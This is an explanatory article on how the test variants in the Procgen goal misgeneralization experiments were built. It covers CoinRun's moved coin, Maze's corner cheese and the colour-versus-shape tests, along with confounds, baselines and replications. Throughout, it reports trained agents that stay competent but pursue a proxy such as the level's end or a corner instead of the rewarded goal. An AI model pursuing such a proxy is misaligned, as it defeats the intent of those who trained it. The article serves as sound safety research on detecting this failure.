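# How test variants were built in the Procgen goal misgeneralization experiments

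## The three games, the agents and what a test variant has to do

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for in training. For example, an agent might dodge every obstacle and then run straight past the prize. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial, error and reward, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier research had mostly studied capability failures, such as an agent falling down the first hole. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on versions of three simple video games, CoinRun, Maze and Heist, in which the rewarded object always or usually went together with something else, such as the right-hand end of the level. They then tested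 the agents on levels that separated the two.

How the test levels were built matters a lot, because moving a coin can also make the level harder or put the coin out of view. A low score then has more than one explanation.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent on mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then moving the arrow to see whether the agent headed for the arrow or the exit. A few days later Matthew Barnett proposed a maze game in which an agent earns reward by opening chests with keys. He expected that an agent trained with scarce keys would learn to collect keys, and would keep collecting them once keys were plentiful and chests rare. Langosco, Koch, Lee Sharkey and Jacob Pfau, who came together through the AI Safety Camp, a research program for newcomers to the field, adapted both ideas. Sharkey suggested using ready-made games and thought of the CoinRun test. In a first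 version of the work, released in 2021, the group described failures of "objective robustness". By the time the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022, they had adopted the term "goal misgeneralization", proposed by Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

### Procgen's levels and rules

All three games come from Procgen, a set of 16 small games that OpenAI released in 2019. As Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues explained in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on the older Atari games keep meeting nearly identical situations, so it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a skill or a roughly memorized route. Procgen was designed to address this by having a program build every level from a number, the level seed. The seed determines the layout, artwork and positions of objects, so the same seed gives the same level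 each time. According to the software's documentation page, *Procgen Benchmark*, two settings, the lowest seed and the number of levels, define a set of levels. An experimenter can therefore train an agent on one block of seeds and test it on another.

At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel color image and chooses one of 15 button combinations, some of which do nothing in some games. The same action in the same situation always has the same result.

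CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, past stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. The seed determines the number and type of platform sections and the positions of crates and obstacles, but not which end the coin is at. In the stock levels (levels as the published generator makes them), getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are the same task, though nobody designed the levels that way for an experiment.

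In Maze a mouse moves up, down, left or right to find a single piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, with every size equally likely. The generator makes them with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a wall between every two neighboring squares and goes through the walls in random order, removing each one unless a route already joins the squares on either side. The finished maze has no loops and every square is reachable, so there is exactly one route between any two squares that doesn't double back. This makes it easier to compare two goals, because the routes to the cheese and to a corner, for example, are the same until they split at a single square, unless one of the two places lies on the way to the other.

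Heist also takes place in a maze generated by Kruskal's algorithm. The player has to steal a gem behind a network of locks in up to three colors, first finding a key of the right color for each lock. The keys the player holds appear in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and his co-authors changed this game the most. To implement Barnett's proposal, they replaced the gem and the colored locks with chests that any key opens, and called the result Keys and Chests.

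### How the agents learn

The agent is a neural network with two outputs. One part, the actor, gives a probability for each button combination. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. Both sit on top of a shared stack of image-processing layers. "Reward to come" has an exact meaning here, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is the discount. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999. A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 90 percent of its face value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 37 percent. The agent has some reason to hurry but can still learn from a prize at the far end of a long level.

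The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It runs 256 copies of the game in parallel for 256 steps each, which yields a batch of 65,536 steps. PPO then makes the actor more likely to repeat an action in similar pictures if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20 percent from its old value in one round. PPO also adjusts the critic's predictions toward the outcomes. After three passes over the batch, the program discards it and collects more data. A normal run lasts 200 million steps, or about 3,000 of these cycles, and takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor of the time.

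The agents normally trained on 100,000 levels in Procgen's "hard" mode, enough to make plain memorization a poor explanation for what they do on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents trained on few levels do much worse on new ones, and that closing the gap can take as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Those agents looked competent because they got through the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

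The agent's network is feedforward, so it has no memory, and it sees only the current picture. Anything that has left the screen therefore can't affect the agent's choices. The critic shapes the actor during training but plays no part in choosing actions afterward, and the two can end up favoring different things.

### Two goals that agree in training

The designers' reward function, R, defines the intended goal, which is getting the coin, reaching the cheese or opening a chest, depending on the game. A second reward function, R′, is never used in training and might, for example, reward reaching the right-hand end of the level. R′ describes a proxy if any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores very well on R′ in the training levels also scores very well on R there. In the test levels, the policies that are best for R′ score badly on R. An agent that scores low on R but high on R′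 in the test levels has misgeneralized its goal. If it scores low on both because it keeps dying or getting stuck, the failure is one of capability.

Suppose an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor and gets one point for touching a bell. In training, the bell always hangs at the far end of the right arm. R rewards touching the bell, and R′ rewards reaching the end of the right arm. An agent that seeks the bell and an agent that always turns right both score one point on every training level, so the reward does not distinguish between them. If the bell hangs in the left arm instead, the agent that seeks the bell still scores one point, while the agent that always turns right scores zero.

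When the reward does not distinguish between the two goals, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point to the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others) and to chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from, to explain which one it learns. Hubinger acknowledged in his proposal that it would not be very surprising if an agent learned the wrong one of two goals that coincide exactly in training. He wanted an environment natural enough to show that the problem does not depend on an artificial setup. CoinRun fits this aim fairly well because its stock levels already contain the coincidence, but Maze fits it less well because the experimenters had to put the cheese in the corner. In Keys and Chests, the proxy is imperfect even in training, since collecting keys helps but the agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

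None of these failures comes from a badly written reward function. The agent that turns right scores low on a function that rewards exactly what its designers intended, whereas an agent exploiting a loophole in its reward function would score high.

Shah and his co-authors add a condition that the 2022 conference paper lacks: the agent must still be *able* to achieve the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally count a model as able to do a task if it would need only a little further tuning to do it well, compared with learning it from scratch. They also define goals by behavior alone, so an agent has a goal if its behavior amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that task. Several goals can therefore fit the same behavior, and a test can at best rule some of them out.

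Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, "agents and devices", which compares whether an agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies or under a mixture of fixed rules that map observations to actions. They computed it only for scripted paths in a small gridworld, not for any of the Procgen games.

### What the test levels need

A test variant is a modified set of levels on which the intended goal and the proxy require different behavior. Moving the goal is not always enough to achieve this. If the experimenter moves the bell to a point halfway along the right arm, the agent that always turns right still touches it on the way and scores its point. The experimenter cannot use such a level to tell the two agents apart, and placing the goal at random will produce some levels of this kind. In Maze, they are the levels where the cheese lies on the only path to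 the corner.

The test level should also require the same skills as the training levels. If the left arm has a gap in the floor and the agent never had to jump in training, its failure to reach the bell is weak evidence about its goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit colored spheres in the right order and has learned to follow an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly and was penalized repeatedly. The agent's abilities remained visibly intact only after the second change, so it makes sense to ask what the agent was pursuing only in that case.

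The experimenter also has to be able to measure accidental success. If the bell hangs in the left arm on half of the test levels and halfway along the right arm on the rest, the agent that always turns right averages 0.5. So does an agent that goes for the bell every time but falls down a hole on half of the levels. The experimenter cannot tell a wrong goal from clumsiness by the average score, and so has to record where each run ended: at the bell, at the end of the right arm without the bell, or at neither. It also helps to know what an agent would score without looking for the goal. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the picture blanked out and found that in hard mode they averaged 5 points out of 10 on CoinRun, 4 on Maze and 2 on Heist. A CoinRun agent that sees nothing therefore gets the coin in about half of the stock levels. Those figures do not carry over to a variant with the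 coin somewhere else, but they show that the baseline score can be well above zero.

Even a variant that meets these requirements can give misleading results, because moving the goal can change other things too, most obviously difficulty. A new position can mean a longer route or a harder jump, and individual Procgen levels differ a great deal in difficulty even within one mode. Reusing the same seeds does not always help. If the modified generator draws an extra random number to place the coin, all its later draws may change, and the same seed then produces a different level. Training a second agent with the goal in varied positions would show that a network of this kind can handle the levels, but not that the first agent had learned the skills they need.

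An agent that walks away from the goal may be ignoring it or may not have seen it. In CoinRun the picture follows the player, so a coin further along may be off the screen, and an agent without memory cannot act on a coin it has passed once the coin is out of view. Maze normally shows the whole maze at once, but when a 25 × 25 maze is drawn in a picture 64 pixels wide, each square, including the one with the cheese, is less than three pixels wide.

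The last confound is the habitual route. Training strengthens particular movements in particular places, as well as any tendency to seek a destination. A CoinRun agent has spent 200 million steps in levels where running and jumping to the right is nearly always correct. If it runs past a coin in the middle of a level, it may be heading for the end of the level, or it may be repeating what it has always done at that kind of platform. The agent would take the same path in either case, so distinguishing the two requires a level that continues beyond the usual end.

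## CoinRun: moving the coin away from the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent on stock levels, with the coin beside the right-hand wall. They changed only the test levels, where they put the coin at a random accessible place. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the work, reported that the agent generally ignored the moved coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often missed it and carried on to the end. The group also tested an agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it behaved the same way, so the result does not depend on one training run.

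The paper does not specify how the generator picks a place for the coin, or what makes a place accessible. The placement rule partly determines the score, because an agent is more likely to miss a coin on a high ledge than one on flat ground in the middle of its route. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with a different training method, published their rule. Their program picks a horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, in steps of 10 percent, and drops the coin there until it lands on something solid. This puts a surface under the coin but doesn't by itself guarantee a route to it. Some coins also land at or near the usual end, where an agent that only runs right will still get them. Scores from the two versions of the test are therefore not directly comparable.

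Koch and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralization (under its earlier name) if the agent reached the right-hand end without the coin, and as a capability failure if it reached neither because it died or got stuck. Whether an agent counts as stuck depends on where it is. In the stock levels, the coin ends the run. A bare end wall does not, so the agent can keep jumping against it until the limit of 1,000 steps. This agent may look stuck, but it has reached the proxy goal. An agent that hops about in front of a monster near the start does count as stuck, because it has reached neither the coin nor the end.

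Descriptions of the experiment usually omit that the agent sometimes picks up the coin by accident. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI agents, describes an agent that ignores the coin and goes to the end of the level. This fairly describes what the agent pursues, but a reader could easily conclude that it almost never gets the coin. In the largest published run of the test, it got the coin in more than half of the levels.

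### What else changes when the coin moves

Moving the coin changes the distance to the reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), who introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, report that a well-played level takes between 50 and 500 steps, depending on its difficulty. At the agents' discount, a coin 500 steps away is initially worth about 61 percent of its full reward. A coin closer to the start is worth more, so an agent that pursued only reward would have every reason to take it.

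An agent that goes for the coin would also face fewer hazards, because touching the coin ends the run. If the coin is halfway along, the agent never meets the saws, monsters and chasms in the second half. An agent that runs to the end faces about as much danger as before. Even a clumsy agent may get some coins that it would have died trying to reach in the stock levels, because they are now close to the start. A low score on moved coins is therefore stronger evidence that an agent isn't pursuing the coin, but quite different agents could get a middling score.

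Moving the coin can make the jumps harder, however. In the stock levels, the wall stops the agent right next to the coin, so it hardly has to aim, but it can overshoot a coin in the middle of a level. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reused the original group's moved-coin levels and found that the coin lay on a ledge in a sizable share of them. Getting such a coin can take a jump of the right height and length. The 2019 CoinRun paper noted that an agent has to know its current velocity to play optimally, and its program showed the velocity as two small squares in a corner of the picture. The Procgen version leaves these squares out by default, and the agents in the 2021 and 2022 experiments saw only a single still picture at a time. An agent that narrowly misses a coin on a ledge may therefore have misjudged the jump,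 whatever goal it was pursuing.

Moving the coin can also keep it off the screen. A coin at about the agent's height normally comes into view before the agent passes it, but one far above or below the agent's route may never appear. In the stock levels the coin is never behind the agent, so the agent gets no practice turning back for it during training.

Finally, there is the end wall. Moving the coin puts a coin where the agent has never seen one, but it also leaves a wall with no coin beside it, which the agent has never seen either. Trinh and colleagues produced some evidence that the bare wall disturbs the agent more. They let an agent trained on stock levels hand control, one step at a time, to a second agent whenever its own choice of action was unusually uncertain. It asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came to the coin. What an agent does after reaching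 the wall is therefore partly a response to a new situation, and the better evidence is what it does earlier, when it passes the coin. (Langosco and colleagues examined the wall separately, by letting the agent walk through it.)

### Coins the agent gets by accident

Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often the agent touches the coin without seeking it. The coin is still in the level and still counts when touched, but it doesn't appear in the image the agent sees, so any pickup is an accident.

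Comparing runs where the agent can see the coin with runs where it can't is a good control because the agent's skill doesn't change. The ledges, monsters and coin positions can also stay the same, and the wall looks equally bare in both conditions. If the agent gets more coins when it can see them, seeing the coin must be affecting its actions.

The ordinary agent missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline, which is slightly at odds with the claim that it ignores the coin completely. The agent may be weakly attracted to the coin, perhaps veering toward it when already very close. But the experiments measured how often the agent reached the end without the coin, and that number can also fall because the agent dies or gets stuck more often. A visible coin in an unfamiliar place might cause some of those failures. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how often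 the agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, or does neither, with the coin visible and invisible.

Shah and colleagues ran the same control and got a clearer result. Their agent, trained with the coin always at the end, earned nearly identical rewards whether or not it could see the moved coin. They concluded that it got its coins by chance on the way to the end. They trained 10 agents from different random starting points and ran each for 1,000 episodes. The difference between two averages over 10,000 episodes each has a standard error of at most about 0.7 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a very slight attraction to the coin but not a strong one. Their agents also had a memory, which the original group's lacked, and were trained with a different algorithm. These differences may explain why the two results don't quite match.

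In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the usual way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. For comparison, they wrote a script that ignores the picture and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The script got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels.

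The difference is 3.63 percentage points. If both ran on 50,000 separate levels, its standard error is

√(0.5913 × 0.4087 / 50,000 + 0.5550 × 0.4450 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0031

or about 0.31 percentage points. The observed difference is more than 11 times as large, and a 95 percent interval for it runs from about 3.0 to 4.2 points. The paper doesn't state how many levels the script played, but this hardly matters. The difference would stay outside the usual range of noise unless the script had played fewer than about 730. A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers chance differences between levels and not between training runs. A second agent trained in the same way might have scored a few points higher or lower.

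The trained agent collected more coins than the script, but it may not have been looking for them. Suppose neither agent responds to the coin, and each touches it in 75 percent of the levels in which it survives long enough to reach the coin's position. If the script gets that far in 74 percent of levels, it collects 0.74 × 0.75 = 55.5 percent of the coins, and if the trained agent gets that far in 78.8 percent, it collects 59.1 percent. These survival rates are invented, but they show that reaching the coin's position about 6.5 percent more often, in relative terms, would account for the whole difference. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the agent had only learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The trained agent could also survive much better than the script but jump over more coins, in which case it might collect slightly more overall while picking up a smaller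 share of the coins it passes. Armstrong and colleagues reported only the share of coins each agent got, which isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

They also noted that their score was quite different from the one in the 2022 paper. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the original group had used a different baseline, and thought their scoring method reasonable. The 59.13 percent is therefore not a better measurement of what the original results measured. The script is also a weaker control than the agent with an invisible coin, which differs from the trained agent only in what it can see of the coin. The script differs in both skill and access to the picture.

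The choice of baseline matters even in levels where the coin hasn't moved. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the score from pressing buttons at random and argued that Procgen results should always include this baseline. On stock CoinRun levels in easy mode, random presses earned 3.28 points out of 10, which means they reached the coin in about a third of the levels. Agents trained with a blanked-out picture do better, since they can still learn that going right earns reward. Random pressing would therefore be too low a baseline for the moved-coin test, since any agent that runs competently would beat it, whether or not it was pursuing the coin. Keshari's figure also doesn't apply to levels with moved coins, but the advice to measure a baseline on exactly the levels the agent plays is still useful.

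Keshari found that scores also depend on how actions are chosen. The experimenter can either sample each action from the network's probabilities or always take the most probable one. The same CoinRun agents scored 5.72 on new levels when they sampled actions and 3.57 when they always took the most probable one, a score statistically indistinguishable from random play. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, and the gap should shrink as further training concentrates the probabilities on one action. Still, always taking the most probable action in a moved-coin test could make a competent agent look incapable. Trinh and colleagues sampled actions, as in training.

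### Misses that come from difficulty

Accidental pickups make an agent seem to pursue the coin more than it does. Coins that are hard to get have the opposite effect, because an agent may go for the coin and fail to get it. Measuring how often this happens requires running an agent that does pursue the coin in the same levels.

Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a system called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which is meant to work out what a reward could have been for when the training levels leave it ambiguous. The agent first trained on stock levels. It then moved mostly to the right in 50 moved-coin levels, saving its pictures from the first 50 steps of each and receiving no reward. ACE compared these pictures with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one matching the right-hand end and one matching the coin. A person looked at an example picture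 for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Moved coins reached |
|---|---|
| Script that moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent trained on stock levels | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
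| ACE agent, told to pursue the coin | 71.70% |

The ACE agent, which was told to pursue the coin, failed to get it in 28.30 percent of levels, 12.57 percentage points less than the standard agent's 40.87 percent. Indifference to the coin therefore can't explain all of the standard agent's misses. The 28.30 percent is also not a reliable measure of how many levels are too hard, because the ACE agent trained only briefly and its learned reward may have been an imperfect proxy for the coin. In the 2019 CoinRun paper, a network from the same family as the original group's got the coin about 98 percent of the time on unmodified levels. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99 percent of the levels in each Procgen game can be solved, though both figures are for coins in their usual place.

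Shah and colleagues treat an agent as capable of a task if it needs only a little further tuning to do it. The short practice here lasted 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the original training. The agent's large improvement in that time suggests that it already had most of the skills it needed, which strengthens the case that the standard agent's problem was partly its goal.

ACE is proprietary. The paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it arrives at the two candidate rewards, so others can't rebuild it from the description. Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman worked for Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, and had a commercial interest in a large gap between their agent and the standard one. This is a reason to want the comparison repeated independently, but the existence of hard coins, which is what matters here, doesn't help the company sell ACE.

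Difficulty can also depend on what the agent is pursuing. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate, the coin lies just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stays on the left and reaches neither the coin nor the end, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. They explain that the monsters don't matter to an agent that stops at the coin, because the run ends before they get near, whereas an agent heading for the end still has to get past them. The standard agent's run would usually count as a capability failure. Yet an equally skilled agent that was more inclined to pursue the coin might have succeeded, so it isn't always as easy to separate the two kinds of failure as the definitions suggest.

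Trinh and colleagues provide a comparison that doesn't rely on ACE. They ran each experiment on 1,000 level seeds. Their second agent, the helper, had trained directly on moved-coin levels with the true reward, and it did better on those levels than the agent trained on stock levels. When they trained a third network to decide at each step which of the two agents should act, the combination got the coin more often than the helper did alone. A better player could evidently have reached some of the coins the helper missed, so the helper's score also gives only a rough idea of how many moved coins are out of reach.

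Other checks need no second agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), whose experiments include Keys and Chests, reports scores on levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same behavior, and also measures how well the agent achieves the proxy. If an agent does well on both but badly where the goals conflict, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. The equivalent for CoinRun would be to run one agent on the same layouts with the coin at the end and with the coin moved, and record how often it reaches the right-hand end in each case.

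### Whether the agent can see the coin

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate a level where the standard agent has run past the coin and keeps jumping up and down at the right-hand wall. The coin is visible behind it, near the bottom of the picture, so at least at that moment, the agent isn't missing the coin because it is out of view. The ACE agent also overshoots the coin on this level, but then turns around and gets it, so the coin was within reach.

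This example is striking, but it is one level that the experimenters picked, and they don't report how often the same thing happens. The ACE agent's success also doesn't prove that the standard agent knew how to turn back, because the ACE agent had trained on levels with moved coins and received two successive images as input.

The network in the replication by Shah and colleagues included a component that carries information from one step to the next, so in principle it could have retained the position of a coin that had gone off the screen. The agent still ran to the end of the level. But nothing in the stock levels rewards remembering a coin, so the network may never have learned to use its memory for that.

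A coin can also be on the screen and still have little effect inside the agent's network. Trinh and colleagues point out that it takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. They compared two versions of the network that decides when to call for help. The version that received the raw picture called for help in 11.4 percent of steps with the coin and never without it. The version that received only the stock-trained agent's internal features called for help less often with the coin (6.1 percent of steps) than without it (13.4 percent). It had learned to call for help near ledges, where coins often lie.

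They concluded that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which goes a bit further than the evidence. Ledges were a good enough cue to earn reward, so the deciding network had little need to extract a faint trace of the coin even if there was one. The comparison does make it likely that the coin is hard to read off from those features. If so, "ignoring the coin" accurately describes the agent's behavior but is misleading if it suggests that the agent notices the coin and chooses not to collect it. The agent may have learned too little about coins, as distinct from the ends of levels, to notice them.

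## Maze: moving the cheese and replacing the goal object

For CoinRun, the experimenters trained the agent on stock levels and changed the test levels. For the first Maze test they did the reverse. Koch and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner and tested it on stock mazes, where the generator puts the cheese in a random place. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as it had in training. (One sentence in the 2021 paper has it going to the lower right corner, which is evidently a slip.)

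The Maze test uses stock levels, which avoids one of the problems with CoinRun. Nobody had to invent a rule for placing the goal, so different groups can run the test on the same kind of level. Maze also has no monsters, saws or chasms, so the mouse can't die. The only possible capability failures are getting stuck and wandering until time runs out.

Koch and colleagues didn't report how often the agent went to the corner, but later work supports their description. The original group trained 15 Maze agents, each with a corner region of a different size for the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined how these agents behaved with the cheese elsewhere. The two agents with the smallest regions, a single square and a 2 × 2 block, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They were trained separately,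 so the result isn't specific to one training run.

### Where the corner is in the picture

The top-right corner is a fixed place in the maze but not in the picture. The game always uses a grid of 25 × 25 squares. When the maze is smaller, the generator centers it and fills the rest of the grid with wall. A maze with an odd width of w squares therefore has its right-hand column at

column = (25 + w) / 2

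counting from the left edge of the grid. In a full-size maze that is column 25, at the edge of the picture. In a 3 × 3 maze it is column 14, just past the middle. Each column is 2.56 pixels wide in the agent's 64-pixel picture, so the center of the corner square lies about 35 pixels from the left in the smallest maze and about 63 pixels in the largest.

The agent must therefore have learned either to detect where the open squares end or to move in a way that takes it there, rather than simply to head for one spot in the picture. The cheese could have marked the corner during training, but in the test the corner was usually empty and the agent still found it.

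Koch and colleagues suspected that agents learned the proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is simple in terms of actions. The CoinRun agent only has to keep moving right, and they thought much the same was true of Maze. But Maze is somewhat harder than this suggests, because a mouse that only moves up and right will often run into a dead end. Reaching the corner in one unfamiliar maze after another takes path-finding, so the agent's success is good evidence that its abilities survived the change of levels.

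### Decision squares

In this small maze, S is where the mouse starts, C is the cheese, T is the top-right corner and # is wall:

```
C  #  .  .  T
.  #  .  #  #
.  .  D  .  .
#  #  #  #  .
S  .  .  .  .
```

The way to the cheese and the way to the corner are the same for the first eight moves: along the bottom, up the right-hand side and back left to D. There they part. The cheese is four more moves away, to the left and then up, and the corner is also four moves away, up and then to the right. Mini and colleagues call D the decision square. Up to that point, a mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse that wants the corner behave identically, and the next move shows which one it is. (A mouse with a fixed preference for up and right never gets that far. It gets stuck at the right-hand end of the middle row, where the only way on is to the left.)

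*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* points out that a maze has at most one decision square. The maze has no loops, so two routes from the start never meet again after they split.

Some mazes can't be used to distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the top-right corner. For example, cheese in the bottom-right square may lie on the only route to the top-right corner. Either mouse would then touch the cheese and end the run with full reward.

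Such levels can greatly inflate the score. In the maze above, 12 of the 16 open squares besides the start are on the route to the corner, counting the corner itself. If the cheese were equally likely to be on any of the 16, a mouse that always went straight to the corner would get it 75 percent of the time. Larger mazes have more side branches, which lowers this share, but the generator makes tiny mazes as often as huge ones. Mini and colleagues discarded mazes without a decision square before analyzing what the agent chose.

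If the corner isn't a dead end, the cheese can lie beyond it. The maze then has no decision square in the strict sense, because the route to the cheese passes through the corner. The two goals still lead to different behavior, since a mouse seeking the corner should stop there and a mouse seeking the cheese should continue. But in training the mouse never reached that corner without finding cheese there, so what it does next is weak evidence about its goal.

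Any score based on whether the mouse eventually gets the cheese has the same problem. Reaching the corner doesn't end the run, so a mouse with plenty of time left may find the cheese by chance while wandering, especially in a small maze. Its move at the decision square is better evidence of its goal.

Even a wrong turn there doesn't show that the mouse noticed the cheese and ignored it, because it may never have learned to look for cheese. When the cheese is always in the corner during training, an agent can earn full reward without learning what cheese looks like. The cheese is also tiny in the agent's picture, but its size can't be the whole explanation, since some agents trained with larger corner regions did go after distant cheese.

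*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a remake called Cheese in the Corner, with different trade-offs. All its mazes are the same size and the favored corner is the top left, so the corner is always at the same place in the picture. The mouse's starting position varies, whereas in Procgen's Maze the mouse always starts in the bottom left. An agent therefore can't rely on a habitual route from one starting square, but it could still learn to move generally up and left, since the corner is always in that direction. The remake also builds its mazes by scattering blocks at random, which can leave several routes to the same place. There may then be no single square where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner.

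### Color or shape

CoinRun and the corner test both examined whether the agent pursued a visible object or a location. Koch and colleagues designed the second Maze test so that the agent could not rely on location. They trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed randomly in the maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow star, which matched the gem's color, and a red gem, which matched its shape. These objects were also placed randomly. The agent almost always went to the yellow star, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

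For the 2022 paper, the group changed the objects. The agent trained on a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Color won again: Langosco and colleagues reported that the agent went for the yellow gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102). As before, they made an exception for cases such as the agent getting stuck, so the figure is a share of the choices it made and not of everything it attempted. Its standard error is

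√(0.89 × 0.11 / 102) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 83 to 95 percent. That is a long way from an even split. As with the CoinRun scores, however, the interval covers only chance differences between levels and not between training runs.

Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted. In the corner test, the reward is for reaching the cheese, so an agent that goes to the corner instead has clearly pursued the wrong goal. Here the reward was for touching a yellow line, which leaves open whether the color or the shape mattered. An agent that takes the yellow gem has misgeneralized if the designer wanted lines, but not if the designer wanted yellow things. The test can still show which feature the agent relies on.

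### Objects the agent couldn't see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) first reran the original test with the original code and found the same preference for the yellow gem over several training runs. They then examined what the agent saw.

The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20 percent. When either object remained visible, it was only one to four colored pixels. The colors also had smaller flaws. The yellow gem and yellow line were slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

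The difference in visibility alone would favor the gem. Suppose an agent has no preference between the objects, goes to whichever one it can see, and splits evenly if it sees both or neither. It will choose the gem in

0.50 + (0.80 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.65

or 65 percent of levels. The observed 89 percent is still well above that, so the original agent probably did prefer the gem. But the fair comparison is 89 against 65, not 89 against 50. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak for this reason. They also suggest that an agent whose target is invisible half of the time may learn some general search method, such as following the left-hand wall, alongside any attraction to the target.

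They then built a simpler version of the test to remove these differences:

| | Original test | Simplified test |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, with padding | Always 5 × 5, no padding |
| Dead ends | Yes | None |
| Line and gem colors | Slightly different yellows | Identical pure colors |
| Invisible to the agent | Line about 50%, gem about 20% | Both shapes visible |
| One training run | About 40 GPU hours | About 40 GPU minutes |

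The dead ends matter because in a maze without loops, one object can block the only path to the other, so an agent pursuing the far object has to touch the near one first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also made reaching either object end the run, with a different reward for each, so they could record which one the agent reached first.

The faster training let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million runs. In the main experiments, they trained 100 agents at a time for 10 million steps each, changing only the training seed. This seed, which is separate from the level seed, sets the network's random starting weights and the levels the agent trains on. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded what it chose and how long it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and an agent moving at random needed about 96, so they could identify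 an incapable agent by its slowness, whatever its preferences.

They also measured how often an agent picked up an object by accident. In mazes with a yellow line and an invisible second object, an agent stepped on the invisible object first in about 20 percent of levels, so they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it.

### The color channels

The first simplified agent, trained on a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as the original agent had. Most of the first 100 agents had the same preference, although several were competent and had none. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the yellow gem. With a blue line, some agents became less competent.

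Changing the wrong color from red to green made many agents appear to care about shape. A general preference for color over shape can't explain this, because neither red nor green is yellow.

Their explanation starts from how the picture reaches the network, as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. A computer screen makes yellow from red and green together, so a yellow line appears in both the red grid and the green grid. The training task is equally easy with either one, and nothing in the reward favors one over the other. Agents that settle on different grids score the same in training but see different things in the test. Against a black background, it works out as follows:

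| Objects in the test | Agent using the red grid | Agent using the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Blue line and yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees only the gem |
| Red line and green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

An agent that relies on the green grid has to take the yellow gem over the red line, because the red line doesn't appear in that grid. When the line is green, both objects appear equally bright in the grid, but the line is the one that looks like the training target. The agent's apparent switch from choosing by color to choosing by shape may therefore come from the same detector.

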